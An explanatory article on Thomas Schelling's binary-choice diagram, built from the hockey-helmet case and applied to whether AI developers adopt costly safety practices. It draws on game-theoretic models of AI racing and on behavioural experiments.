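# Schelling's binary-choice diagram and whether AI developers adopt safety practices

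## How Schelling's diagram works

Schelling's binary-choice diagram graphs an either-or choice in which one party's payoff depends on how many others choose each way. The economist Thomas Schelling called such situations binary choices with externalities, an externality being the effect of one party's choice on another's payoff. He published the diagram in a journal article, *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), and covered the subject in the last chapter of his book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978). A company that builds AI systems faces such a choice when it decides whether to adopt a costly safety practice that its rivals may or may not adopt.

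Schelling began with ice hockey. In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a stick to the head, and *Newsweek* reported on why players still didn't wear helmets. The Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. Many players believed a helmet would make them play worse, and others feared ridicule from opponents. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league forced them to, they would all wear helmets and nobody would mind. Don Awrey, shaken by the sight of Green, announced that he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that viewers of Boston's Channel 38 knew he didn't.

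### Reading the two curves

The diagram's horizontal axis shows how many of the others adopt, from none at the left to all at the right. The vertical axis shows payoff. One curve shows a single chooser's payoff from adopting at each point along the horizontal axis, and a second shows the same chooser's payoff from not adopting. (Schelling calls adopting Right and not adopting Left.) In the basic version, everybody has the same pair of curves, and only the number of adopters matters, not who they are.

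The number of adopters tends to rise where the adopting curve is higher, because holdouts gain by switching, and to fall where it is lower, because adopters gain by quitting. An equilibrium is a number of adopters at which nobody gains by switching alone. It can lie at either end of the diagram or where the curves cross. An equilibrium is stable if a small change in the number of adopters leads to switches that reverse the change, and unstable if it leads to switches that enlarge it.

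In an invented example, eleven AI developers each choose whether to adopt a safety practice, and x is the number of the other ten who adopt it. A developer's payoff is x if it doesn't adopt and 2x − 6 if it does. When no others adopt, adopting lowers a developer's payoff by 6. Each additional adopter raises the payoff by 1 for a developer that hasn't adopted and by 2 for one that has.

| Others who adopt (x) | Not adopting pays | Adopting pays | Better choice |
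|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | not adopt |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | not adopt |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | not adopt |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | not adopt |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | equal |
| 7 | 7 | 8 | adopt |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | adopt |

If no developers adopt, each gets 0, and one that adopted alone would get −6. If all adopt, each gets 14, and one that dropped out would get 10. No developer gains by switching alone in either situation, so this case has two equilibria. The curves cross at x = 6, the tipping point. With seven adopters, each of the remaining four developers sees 7 others adopting and adopts too, because adopting pays 8 and staying out pays 7. With six adopters, each adopter sees only 5 others adopting and drops out, because staying in pays 4 and dropping out pays 5.

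A smaller group can still gain by adopting. A coalition of four breaks even, because each member sees three others adopt and gets 0, the same as if nobody had adopted. In a coalition of five, each member gets 2, so five is the smallest viable coalition, the number Schelling called k. Its members have reason to resent the six outsiders, who get 5 each without adopting. Any one member could also raise its own payoff from 2 to 4 by quitting, so something such as a contract has to bind the five together. A coalition of six also benefits its members but still needs that bond, and outsiders don't begin to join until the coalition reaches seven.

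### What changes with the size of the group

With the same curves but only six developers, each developer has at most five others who can adopt, so the table ends at the fourth row. Not adopting has the higher payoff in all four rows, by 6 when nobody else adopts and by 1 when everybody else does. Yet each developer would get 4 if all adopted and 0 if none did. This is a multi-person prisoner's dilemma, named after a two-person game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

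Schelling concluded that the prisoner's dilemma deserves less special status than it usually gets, because it can be a two-equilibrium case with too few people to reach the point where adopting becomes the better choice. If the group shrinks further, to three developers, even the dilemma disappears. Unanimous adoption would then give each developer a payoff of −2, so they would gain nothing by agreeing to it.

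In the six-developer case, a coalition of five is still viable, and each member gets a payoff of 2. The sixth developer stays out because it gets 5 outside the coalition and would get 4 inside. Schelling noted that a coalition can influence such outsiders only by threatening to disband. Here, each of the five members would lose 2 if the coalition carried out that threat.

A more crowded field does not always make adoption easier, because the truncation works only if payoffs depend on the *number* of adopters. Suppose instead that they depend on the share of other developers who adopt, so that the payoff for not adopting is ten times the share and the payoff for adopting is twenty times the share minus 6. Six developers are then in the same position as eleven, since each gets 14 if all adopt and would get 10 by dropping out alone. In other cases the outcome depends on the number of holdouts.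 In Schelling's whaling example, if enough ships hunt without limit, no group of whalers can gain by limiting its catch, and every new entrant makes things worse.

### Fines, and when a regulator can drop them

A fine on non-adopters lowers the not-adopting curve by the amount of the fine. With eleven developers, a fine of 3 moves the crossing from 6 to 3, so four adopters are enough to bring in the rest, instead of seven. The fine alone does not start adoption, because when nobody has adopted, a holdout gets −3 and a lone adopter gets −6. But once all eleven have adopted, the regulator can repeal the fine, because a developer that dropped out would then get 10 instead of 14.

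With six developers, the same fine makes the curves cross at the same point, and once four have adopted, the others again follow. If the fine is then repealed, each of the six can gain 1 by leaving, so the agreement collapses. A permanent fine just above 1 is enough to keep all six in the agreement. If none has adopted and no coalition goes first, it takes a fine of more than 6 to get them to adopt.

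In these figures, the gap between the curves narrows as more developers join. Schelling pointed out that it can also widen. For example, the more other whalers limit their catch, the more whales a cheat can take, so a penalty large enough to start the agreement may be too small to sustain it.

### "If the others did" and "if the league made us"

The two cases look the same at the bad outcome, where nobody adopts and nobody wants to go first, although everybody would prefer that all adopted. They differ at the right-hand end of the diagram, where everyone else has adopted. There, one party among the six would still gain by dropping out, while one among the eleven developers would not.

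A player who says "I would if the others did" is describing a case with two equilibria, if what he says is true. A player who says "I would if the league made us" is comparing everybody in helmets with nobody in helmets. Everybody in helmets is better in both cases (14 or 4, against 0), so his statement doesn't show which case he is in. The *Newsweek* player said something close to both. The distinction matters here because AI companies make similar conditional statements about safety.

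Later readers have tended to favour the prisoner's dilemma reading. A columnist in the Taipei Times argued in 2005 that a player without a helmet gains an edge, perhaps because he sees and hears a little better, and that the edge disappears when everyone else also plays without one. The columnist also reported that players almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots, but did not name a ballot. Such a vote would be sensible under either reading. In an interview with Steelman (2005), published in *Thomas Schelling*, Schelling described the episode as one in which everyone might wish to be compelled to do what they would not do individually, which also fits both readings.

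In August 1979 the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for players who signed their first professional contract after 1 June 1979, and let veterans opt out by signing a waiver. Most players had already switched to helmets. Hockey Blog in Canada's *Waiving Off Safety* (2020) quotes a statement by the league and the players' association that 70% wore a helmet in the 1978–79 season, and *Helmet holdouts the last players to wear helmets in the NHL* (Barry, 2019) also reports that about 30% did not. By December 1987 only 12 players still went without one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The NHL*.

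The league then tried something close to the test needed to answer the diagnostic question when it made helmets optional for everybody from the 1992–93 season. According to Barry (2016), *The NHLs five most memorable gimmicks from the 1990s*, the aim was to make players easier to recognise on television. Five veterans were already playing without helmets. Only one other player, Greg Smyth of Calgary, took his off in the regular season, and he put it back on after three or ten games (accounts differ). Bobby Hull's son Brett went bareheaded in the 1993 All-Star Game but would not do so in an ordinary match, which he called "too dangerous". The league restored the rule after two seasons.

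So when nearly everyone else wore a helmet, almost nobody chose to go without one. That counts against a prisoner's dilemma, at least by 1992. It is weaker evidence that the players of 1969 faced two equilibria, because seven in ten put on helmets before the league required it. If the players had been identical and started at the equilibrium without helmets, none would have worn one until enough of them switched together. The curves may also have shifted by 1992. If players had grown used to helmets, or the helmets had improved, players might by then have preferred to wear one whatever the others did.

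### When the parties differ

A single pair of curves for all players also fits the holdouts badly, because they wouldn't keep a helmet on however many other players wore helmets. Ron Duguay told Barry that he disliked having anything on his head. Brad Marsh wore a helmet after a concussion, found that opponents hit him with more dirty shots, and took it off. Craig MacTavish, the last player without a helmet, retired in 1997.

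Schelling dealt with such differences by giving each party its own crossing point, or threshold, which is the number of other adopters it needs to see before it prefers to adopt. From the thresholds he built what he called the curve of induced choices. The curve's height shows how many parties would want to adopt if they saw the number of adopters on the horizontal axis. A 45-degree line marks where the two numbers are equal. Adoption grows where the curve is above the line, because more parties want to adopt than have done so, and shrinks where the curve is below it. Reading from left to right, a crossing is a stable equilibrium if the curve passes from above the line to below it, and a tipping point if the curve passes from below to above.

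Small differences in thresholds can have large effects. If the eleven developers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, the first adopts unprompted, the second adopts after seeing one adopter, the third after seeing two, and so on until all eleven have adopted. If the second developer's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first still adopts, but no one else adopts after seeing only one adopter, so adoption stops there. The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out models of this type in 1978, and Bischi and Merlone (2009), in *Global Dynamics in Binary Choice Models with Social Influence*, say these models help explain outcomes that seem at odds with what individuals prefer.

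Adoption can also stall partway because the parties differ. Schelling drew a population in which, once a first fifth adopts, others join until the total reaches two fifths. Adoption stops there, even though a coalition of up to four fifths would be worthwhile for its members. Wider adoption can therefore be worthwhile for adopters even when only a stable minority has adopted.

### Half-measures and rules

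A third option can sometimes move a group to full adoption. Schelling supposed an intermediate choice that benefits others as much as full adoption does but pays the chooser differently. In the eleven-developer example, suppose a half-measure pays x + 1. This is always 1 more than not adopting pays, so all eleven take it up. With ten others contributing, each developer would get 14 from full adoption and 11 from the half-measure, so everyone switches to full adoption and the half-measure is never the final outcome. Schelling admitted that it may be hard to think of a real case. The example also relies on a strong assumption, since a less demanding half-measure would ordinarily do less for others than full adoption.

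Schelling also observed that a rule can change payoffs merely by existing. Hockey players went bareheaded partly out of vanity and fear of ridicule, since teammates may take a voluntary helmet as a sign of cowardice. Nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. A league rule therefore removes some of the embarrassment of wearing a helmet, as well as adding a penalty for going without one. A player who would have quit a voluntary agreement might willingly keep a compulsory helmet on. For the rest of the article, Schelling set this effect aside and assumed that payoffs depend only on the choices people make, not on what brought those choices about.

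### What the diagram leaves out

The diagram has no clock. Granovetter objected in 1978 that Schelling had not treated the sequence of events in time, and Bischi and Merlone took up the objection by writing down an explicit process. In each period everybody compares the payoffs of the period before. If adopting paid more, some of the holdouts switch; if it paid less, some of the adopters quit. With s for the share adopting, A and N for the payoffs to adopting and not adopting, and t for the period, the upward step is

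s(t+1) = s(t) + δ · g(λ[A − N]) · (1 − s(t)).

Here δ is the upper limit on the fraction of holdouts who can switch at once, λ is the speed of reaction, and g is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as the payoff gap grows.

Their result confirms Schelling's when there are two equilibria. However fast people react, a group moves steadily to "none adopt" if it starts below the crossing and to "all adopt" if it starts above. The objection is stronger when the curves cross the other way, so that adopting pays when few do it but not when many do. For example, drivers who hear of a traffic jam may all stay home, then all set out the next day when they hear the roads are clear, overshooting the balance each time. If people react quickly enough, the number of adopters can cycle forever or move chaotically.

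When the curves cross twice, a group that starts with more adopters can end up with fewer. Schelling's example was garden insecticide, which is wasted if no neighbours spray and unnecessary if they all do. In one numerical example with such curves, Bischi and Merlone found a tipping point at about 59% adoption and an equilibrium at about 85%. With fast reactions, a group that began at 90% settled at the equilibrium, while a group that began at 98% overreacted, fell below the tipping point and ended at zero.

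The 1978 book partly meets the objection. Bischi and Merlone note that its third chapter discusses overshooting and cycles in words, which the 1973 article does not. The book also did more than the article to spread the idea of critical mass, the point beyond which an activity keeps itself going. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* treats the book as a key event and says the article covers the idea only briefly, within a more general analysis. The book's chapter on the diagram is titled "Hockey Helmets, Daylight Saving, and Other Binary Choices", which drops the concealed weapons from the article's title.

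Schelling himself wrote in his 1973 article that every "equilibrium" in it should read "potential equilibrium", because he had left open the order and timing of choices, whether people could reverse them, what they knew of one another's choices, and how they might bargain or organise. Xue later found, in *Collective Behavior with Endogenous Thresholds*, that collective outcomes are sensitive to both timing and reversibility. Xue also identified a motive that Bischi and Merlone's short-sighted choosers lack, which is that a party may join in order to encourage others to join after it. One of the eleven developers might therefore accept −6 for a while if it expected enough others to follow to give it 14 later.

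## What formal models say about AI developers

Writers who disagree about whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma mostly agree that a developer loses by holding back alone (the left-hand end of Schelling's diagram). They disagree about whether the last developer gains by racing ahead once all the others have slowed down (the right-hand end).

### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, treats restraint as a binary choice with externalities, in which a developer either slows down to test its systems and wait for regulation, or accelerates. Dasdan argues that a developer always does better by accelerating. Even if all its competitors hold back, accelerating gives it a head start that may win it the whole market, and if they accelerate, it becomes obsolete by holding back. Yet everybody would be better off if all developers held back.

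Dasdan cites Schelling's 1973 article and lists hockey helmets among the cases in which not adopting always gives the higher payoff. The seasons in which the league left helmets optional make this doubtful. Dasdan also credits Schelling with the insight that the temptation to defect grows with the number of actors. But with the payoffs used earlier, the group of eleven escaped the dilemma and the group of six did not.

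The argument has a more serious problem. Dasdan anticipates the objection that a developer confident of winning might prefer the race, and replies that the winner would probably deploy an unsafe system, so even winning has a negative expected value. This supports the claim that everyone loses from the race, but it contradicts the claim that accelerating always pays, because a developer whose competitors have all held back would then do better to hold back too.

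*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, depends on this same payoff, though it doesn't mention Schelling. Each of two players, which could be companies or countries, either builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pauses. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds, it may lose control of its AI, which is equally disastrous for both. Otherwise the builder wins some amount and the other side loses the same amount. If both build, each has an even chance of building it first. The table gives expected payoffs when winning is worth 1 and disaster −9.

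| Chance of disaster | Other builds: build | Other builds: pause | Other pauses: build | Other pauses: pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.45 | −1.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20% | −1.8 | −2.6 | −1 | 0 |

If the other side builds, building is better whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 20%. If the other side pauses, building is better at 5% but worse at 20%. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma at the lower risk and a two-equilibrium case at the higher one. Game theorists call the two-player version of the two-equilibrium case a stag hunt. The game changes from one type to the other when the chance of disaster reaches W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from disaster. That threshold is 10% here, and it would be 1% if disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good.

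This threshold does not depend on how much the loser of a race suffers, because a player whose rival has paused cannot lose the race. This matters because the post is answering Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the risk of doom is "well north of 50%", since a side that holds back could end up at the mercy of one that doesn't. Under the post's formula, the threshold reaches 50% only if winning is as good as disaster is bad.

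Some of the assumptions favour the post's conclusion. Pausing has no downside in the model, but one commenter pointed out that a leader might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The model also assumes that a lone builder runs the same risk as two builders in a race. In practice a developer without rivals could take more care, which would make building while others pause more attractive.

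Grace (2026) also argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast isn't clearly good, even for selfish reasons. The prisoner's dilemma is still a common starting point. Root (2026) begins *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China.

The post's two-equilibrium case is also fragile when extended to more players. Suppose that only one of eleven developers can win. Once any developer builds, all eleven risk disaster whatever they do, and those that pause give up their chance of winning. A developer therefore does better by pausing only if all ten others pause. On Schelling's diagram, the tipping point is then at the far right, so no minority can get the rest to pause, and one holdout is enough to undo an agreement.

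### When some adopters are enough

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, assume that a safety effort can succeed without everyone taking part. In their model, AI researchers in groups such as labs each decide whether to follow an ethical guideline. Each researcher starts with an endowment of 1 and gives up an amount c to follow the guideline. If enough members of the group follow it, nobody loses anything more. If too few do, everyone in the group loses a fraction m of the endowment with probability r. A researcher who follows the guideline therefore expects 1 − c if the effort succeeds and 1 − rm − c if it fails. A researcher who doesn't follow it expects 1 if the effort succeeds and 1 − rm if it fails.

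Take a group of six that needs three adopters, with a cost of 0.1 and an expected loss (rm) of 0.5.

| Others who adopt | Not adopting pays | Adopting pays | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | not adopt |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | adopt |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | not adopt |

A researcher benefits from adopting only if exactly two others adopt. The equilibria are therefore no adopters and exactly three adopters, so universal adoption is not an equilibrium. On Schelling's diagram, the payoff curves for adopting and not adopting cross twice. Schelling's example of this shape was a committee whose members would each attend a meeting if the quorum depended on them, but would otherwise rather stay away.

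The three adopters are a viable coalition and need no binding contract, because any adopter that quit would lower its own payoff from 0.9 to 0.5. The other three developers get 1 each and are permanent free riders.

LaCroix and Mohseni then sort a population of 100 researchers into groups at random and let them imitate one another, with a tendency to copy those who are doing better. They find four kinds of outcome:

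- Universal non-adoption is the only stable state, as in a prisoner's dilemma.
- Non-adoption and a mixture of adopters and free riders are both stable, but the population spends most of its time near non-adoption.
- The same two states are stable, but the population spends most of its time near the mixture.
- Universal adoption is the only stable state, which happens rarely.

The mixture arises in groups of six because a researcher's choice matters only if exactly two of the other five adopt. In a large population, the chance of this peaks at about 35%, when 40% of researchers adopt. Adopting is then worth about 0.17 on average and costs 0.1. Adoption tends to grow when the share of adopters is between roughly 20% and 63%, and to die out when it is lower. If the groups have twenty members and need ten adopters, one person's choice matters at most 18% of the time. Adopting is then worth at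 most 0.09, less than it costs, so only non-adoption is stable. The same is true in groups of six if the cost doubles.

These figures agree with LaCroix and Mohseni's general finding that adoption is more likely when it requires little sacrifice, when groups are small, and when people think failure is likely and serious. They recommend aiming agreements at small groups such as individual labs. That advice makes sense for guidelines whose benefits stay within the group, but it is less useful against a catastrophe that would reach everybody, because each group would still be exposed to the risks the others create. LaCroix and Mohseni also assume that people who say they will cooperate do so.

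### When rivals can respond

In the models so far, no developer can punish a rival for defecting. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each advance their capability at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm's technology stays within what safety work can handle. Beyond that limit, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes and permanently ends their profits. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a proportional rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it at a smaller rate β. Pacing means that both firms advance at speed g, right at the limit.

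The hazard may rise as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety, so Fudenberg and Koh reduce it to a single number. Their effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the safety limit worth exactly what it is worth under the changing one. The main theorem compares it with two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | only racing |
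| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | only pacing |

The cutoffs measure the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. When both firms pace instead of racing, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than that, both earn more by racing together, so they face no dilemma, although the public may be much worse off. A firm that slows alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's capability keeps growing. If the hazard exceeds even that, a firm with a lead gains by slowing to the safety limit for a while, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

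The middle region bears most directly on the dispute over the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the discount rate is 3, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. Suppose also that the hazard is constant at 0.9. If each firm had to choose one speed at the start and keep it forever, the payoffs per unit of initial profit would be as follows.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
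| Pace | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Race | 0.417 | 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. A firm that starts to race against a pacing rival soon faces a racing rival, so it ends up with 0.345 instead of 0.417, which is less than the 0.400 it would have kept by pacing. The ability to respond turns the prisoner's dilemma into a two-equilibrium case. Racing remains an equilibrium because slowing down achieves little against a rival that will race regardless. But a firm may lose little by trying. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader gets 0.3396 if it slows until its rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races from the start.

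Hidden capabilities weaken the threat that sustains pacing. If a firm can keep new models private for a time, it can race unnoticed and build a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. With the numbers above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can survive a lag in detection of up to about 0.6 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive a lag of any length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the firms, such as the non-profit METR, could shorten the lag.

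Faster safety progress helps pacing but may not rule out racing. As g rises, a firm gives up less growth by pacing, so both cutoffs fall. But a racing firm's capability also pulls ahead of safety more slowly, so the effective hazard can fall too. If the hazard is proportional to the distance between capability and safety, the two effects nearly offset each other as g approaches 1. With the same α, β and discount rate, racing is still an equilibrium whenever each unit of distance adds less than 4 to the hazard, however close g comes to 1. If the hazard instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as capability passes the safety limit, fast enough safety progress does rule out racing.

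A firm can see its rival's moves without trusting it. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models a race in which stopping is irreversible and each firm may suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and more transparency can do harm because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

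### Racing when winning is worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the either-or choice with a budget that each firm divides between speed, which improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

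Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms race because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, and taking part gives them a chance to win. In the 20% row of the earlier table, winning a race is worth −1 and losing one is worth −2.6, so a player whose rival is racing prefers to race. That row also has two equilibria. If the comparison carries over, firms that race at a loss would all keep to a general halt once it was in place.

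Such firms may also welcome regulation for selfish reasons, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to cut back on safety to keep up. Bueno de Mesquita suggested this could explain why some AI leaders call for stricter rules while investing billions in development. A firm could want such a rule in either a prisoner's dilemma or a case with two equilibria, as could the hockey player who would wear a helmet if the league made him.

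In this model, limits on resources such as computing power always delay AGI, but their effect on its danger depends on whether the number of firms is above the same critical number. Below it, each firm expects to gain from AGI, and extra resources let it spend more on safety as well as on speed, so a limit makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Above it, a limit reduces the danger. Dziuda therefore favours policies that hold down the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

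Polborn, one of the three, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players compete by pushing an unsafe activity further, and all of them suffer a disaster if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, but adding more makes players less reckless. The effect of adding competitors therefore depends on how the race is modeled.

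### What the models leave out

Models like these can show which conditions lead to which case. Secrecy, distrust and a risk that is low relative to the prize favour racing, while higher risk and quick detection make a two-equilibrium case more likely. But the models take the size of the risk and the speed of detection as inputs, so they cannot show which case today's developers are in. LaCroix and Mohseni call such results tentative hypotheses that need to be combined with evidence. That evidence is thin. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals, and several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but little is known about how well those measures work in the long run.

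The basic diagram also counts adopters without showing which firms they are. This matters in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where only the leading firm's capability creates risk. If one firm paces and the other races, the result is harmless while the racer is catching up but dangerous once the racer passes the safety limit.

The amount of restraint matters too. Dasdan accepts that real choices may look continuous but argues that they often reduce to cooperating or defecting. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows how much this simplification can leave out. In Gan's model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses top experts in every field. Labs that race use half their computing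 power for this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule shared by all three labs lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations, not estimates.

A lab that halved its research share, from 50% to 25%, would still finish in about 22 months, because its total computing power keeps growing. On Schelling's binary-choice diagram, it would count as having slowed down. If one lab adopts the share that the common rule would set, its rivals slow down only partly. The diagram cannot show this partial response because it gives each rival only two choices, to follow or not.

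It also matters which safety practice is counted. Gan finds that if every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety but could still choose its own speed, the risk would fall only to about 54%. All three labs would still be racing even though they had all adopted the practice.

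## What experiments with people show

Formal models assume that developers compare payoffs and choose the option with the higher one. Experiments with paid volunteers can test that assumption, because the experimenters set the payoffs and so know which version of Schelling's diagram the players face. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports such a test for a race between two technology companies.

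### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to act for one of the companies. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Two Safe players got 1 point each, and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

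Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair's group. At the 60% maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. One player's setback did not affect the other player.

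### The curves behind the game

The version of Schelling's diagram below was calculated for this report from the payoffs in Fernández Domingos and Han, who do not draw the diagram themselves. It treats Safe as adopting and Unsafe as not adopting, and assumes that each player makes the same choice in every round and meets a random opponent. A Safe player then earns an average of 59 against another Safe player (half the prize plus 1 point a round) and 5.4 against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe player's average earnings are one minus the maximum risk, multiplied by 121.6 against a Safe player or by 68 against another Unsafe one.

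| Maximum risk | Safe pays, none to all others Safe | Unsafe pays, none to all others Safe | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 to 59 | 61.2 to 109.4 | none |
| 60% | 5.4 to 59 | 27.2 to 48.6 | 68% Safe |
| 90% | 5.4 to 59 | 6.8 to 12.2 | 3% Safe |

At 10% risk, Unsafe always has the higher expected payoff. Two Unsafe players also expect more (61.2 each) than two Safe players (59 each), so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. At 60% risk there are two equilibria. The tipping point is at about 68% of players choosing Safe, and the smallest viable coalition is about 41% of players. At 90% risk both equilibria remain, but the tipping point falls to about 3%.

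The game is a prisoner's dilemma at risk levels between those in the first two rows. Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas imply that two Safe players do better than two Unsafe ones once the maximum risk passes about 13%, but that Unsafe remains the better reply to a Safe player until the risk reaches about 52%. None of the three groups faced a maximum risk in that range, so the experiment did not test the prisoner's dilemma that Dasdan and others say AI developers face.

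### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted, before collecting data, that players would choose Safe more often at 90% risk than at 60%. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an earlier model that supports this prediction. In that model, players copy whoever earns more, and the prize is much larger than the earnings from any one round. If Unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as Safe ones, Safe play is better for everybody once the risk exceeds 33%, but imitation leads to Safe play only above 78%. A risk of 60% falls between these thresholds, in the model's "dilemma zone", and 90% is above both.

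Contrary to the prediction, players chose Unsafe in 56% of their moves at both original levels of risk. They chose it in 64% of moves at 10% risk, but that comparison is weaker because Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and about two thirds of its members were South African, compared with under a quarter of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe play is also not statistically significant in their regressions. Before the race, each participant had picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70 points. Their taste for risk, as measured by this choice, did not predict Unsafe play either.

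The result at 90% risk is hard to reconcile with the payoff curves. If 44% of the other players always played Safe, matching the share of Safe moves, a player who always played Safe would expect about 29 points and one who always played Unsafe about 9. At 60% risk, 44% is below the tipping point, so the frequent Unsafe play there is less surprising.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns with regressions covering 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. When a player had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe in the next round by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607). Each step a player fell behind also raised the odds by about a third when both players had just played Safe.

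The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weak. The estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move against a Safe opponent, the estimate changes sign. The evidence for a response to the opponent is stronger, but that estimate falls to 0.28 (p = 0.057) in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance. They warn that these results are associations, since each move depends on the whole history of the race.

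### Why the players departed from the curves

Real players can change course during a race, which undermines the Safe equilibrium. A player whose opponent always plays Safe can open with one Unsafe move, play Safe from then on and win by half a step. In a nine-round race at the 90% maximum, that move carries a 10% risk of a setback and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the opponent's previous move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these strategies included, the only equilibria at 10% and 60% risk are between players who open with Unsafe and keep playing it against each other. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to open with Safe and copy. Against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, a copier who opens with Safe stays half a step behind, so it loses the prize but avoids the setback.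 Over nine rounds it earns 16.6, while a player who also plays Unsafe from the start ties and expects 6.8.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, being able to respond to a rival made restraint possible, but here it makes restraint harder at 60% risk. A lead of half a step wins the whole prize, so a player who waits to copy a rival's move acts a round too late.

Responding explains the result at 60% but not the one at 90%, where the theory still predicts much more Safe play than people chose. Fernández Domingos and Han's model of imitation fits the data best when its players only weakly favour successful strategies and often switch at random. The experiment's design may have contributed to this, because each volunteer played only one race and any setback came after the last move. Nobody could learn from experience that Unsafe play was a mistake and then switch, as people do in Schelling's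 account.

A two-player game also has no minority that could tip the rest. The 68% tipping point instead becomes a confidence threshold. If both players must stick to one choice, a player should choose Safe only when at least 68% sure that the opponent will too.

### When the danger is shared

A setback in the race hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe could hit every developer. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a game with a shared danger as a model of climate change. *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, by Milinski and Innocenti, reports a later version played by 540 students in groups of six. Each student started with £40 and paid £0, £2 or £4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached £120, all six kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that all six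 would lose everything.

The game fits Schelling's diagram if each player can pay only a fair share of £20 or nothing. When all five other players pay, a payer keeps £20 and a non-payer expects £4. When fewer of them pay, a payer expects £2 and a non-payer still expects £4. Paying is therefore worthwhile only if all the others pay, so this version of the game has two equilibria, with the tipping point at the far right of the diagram.

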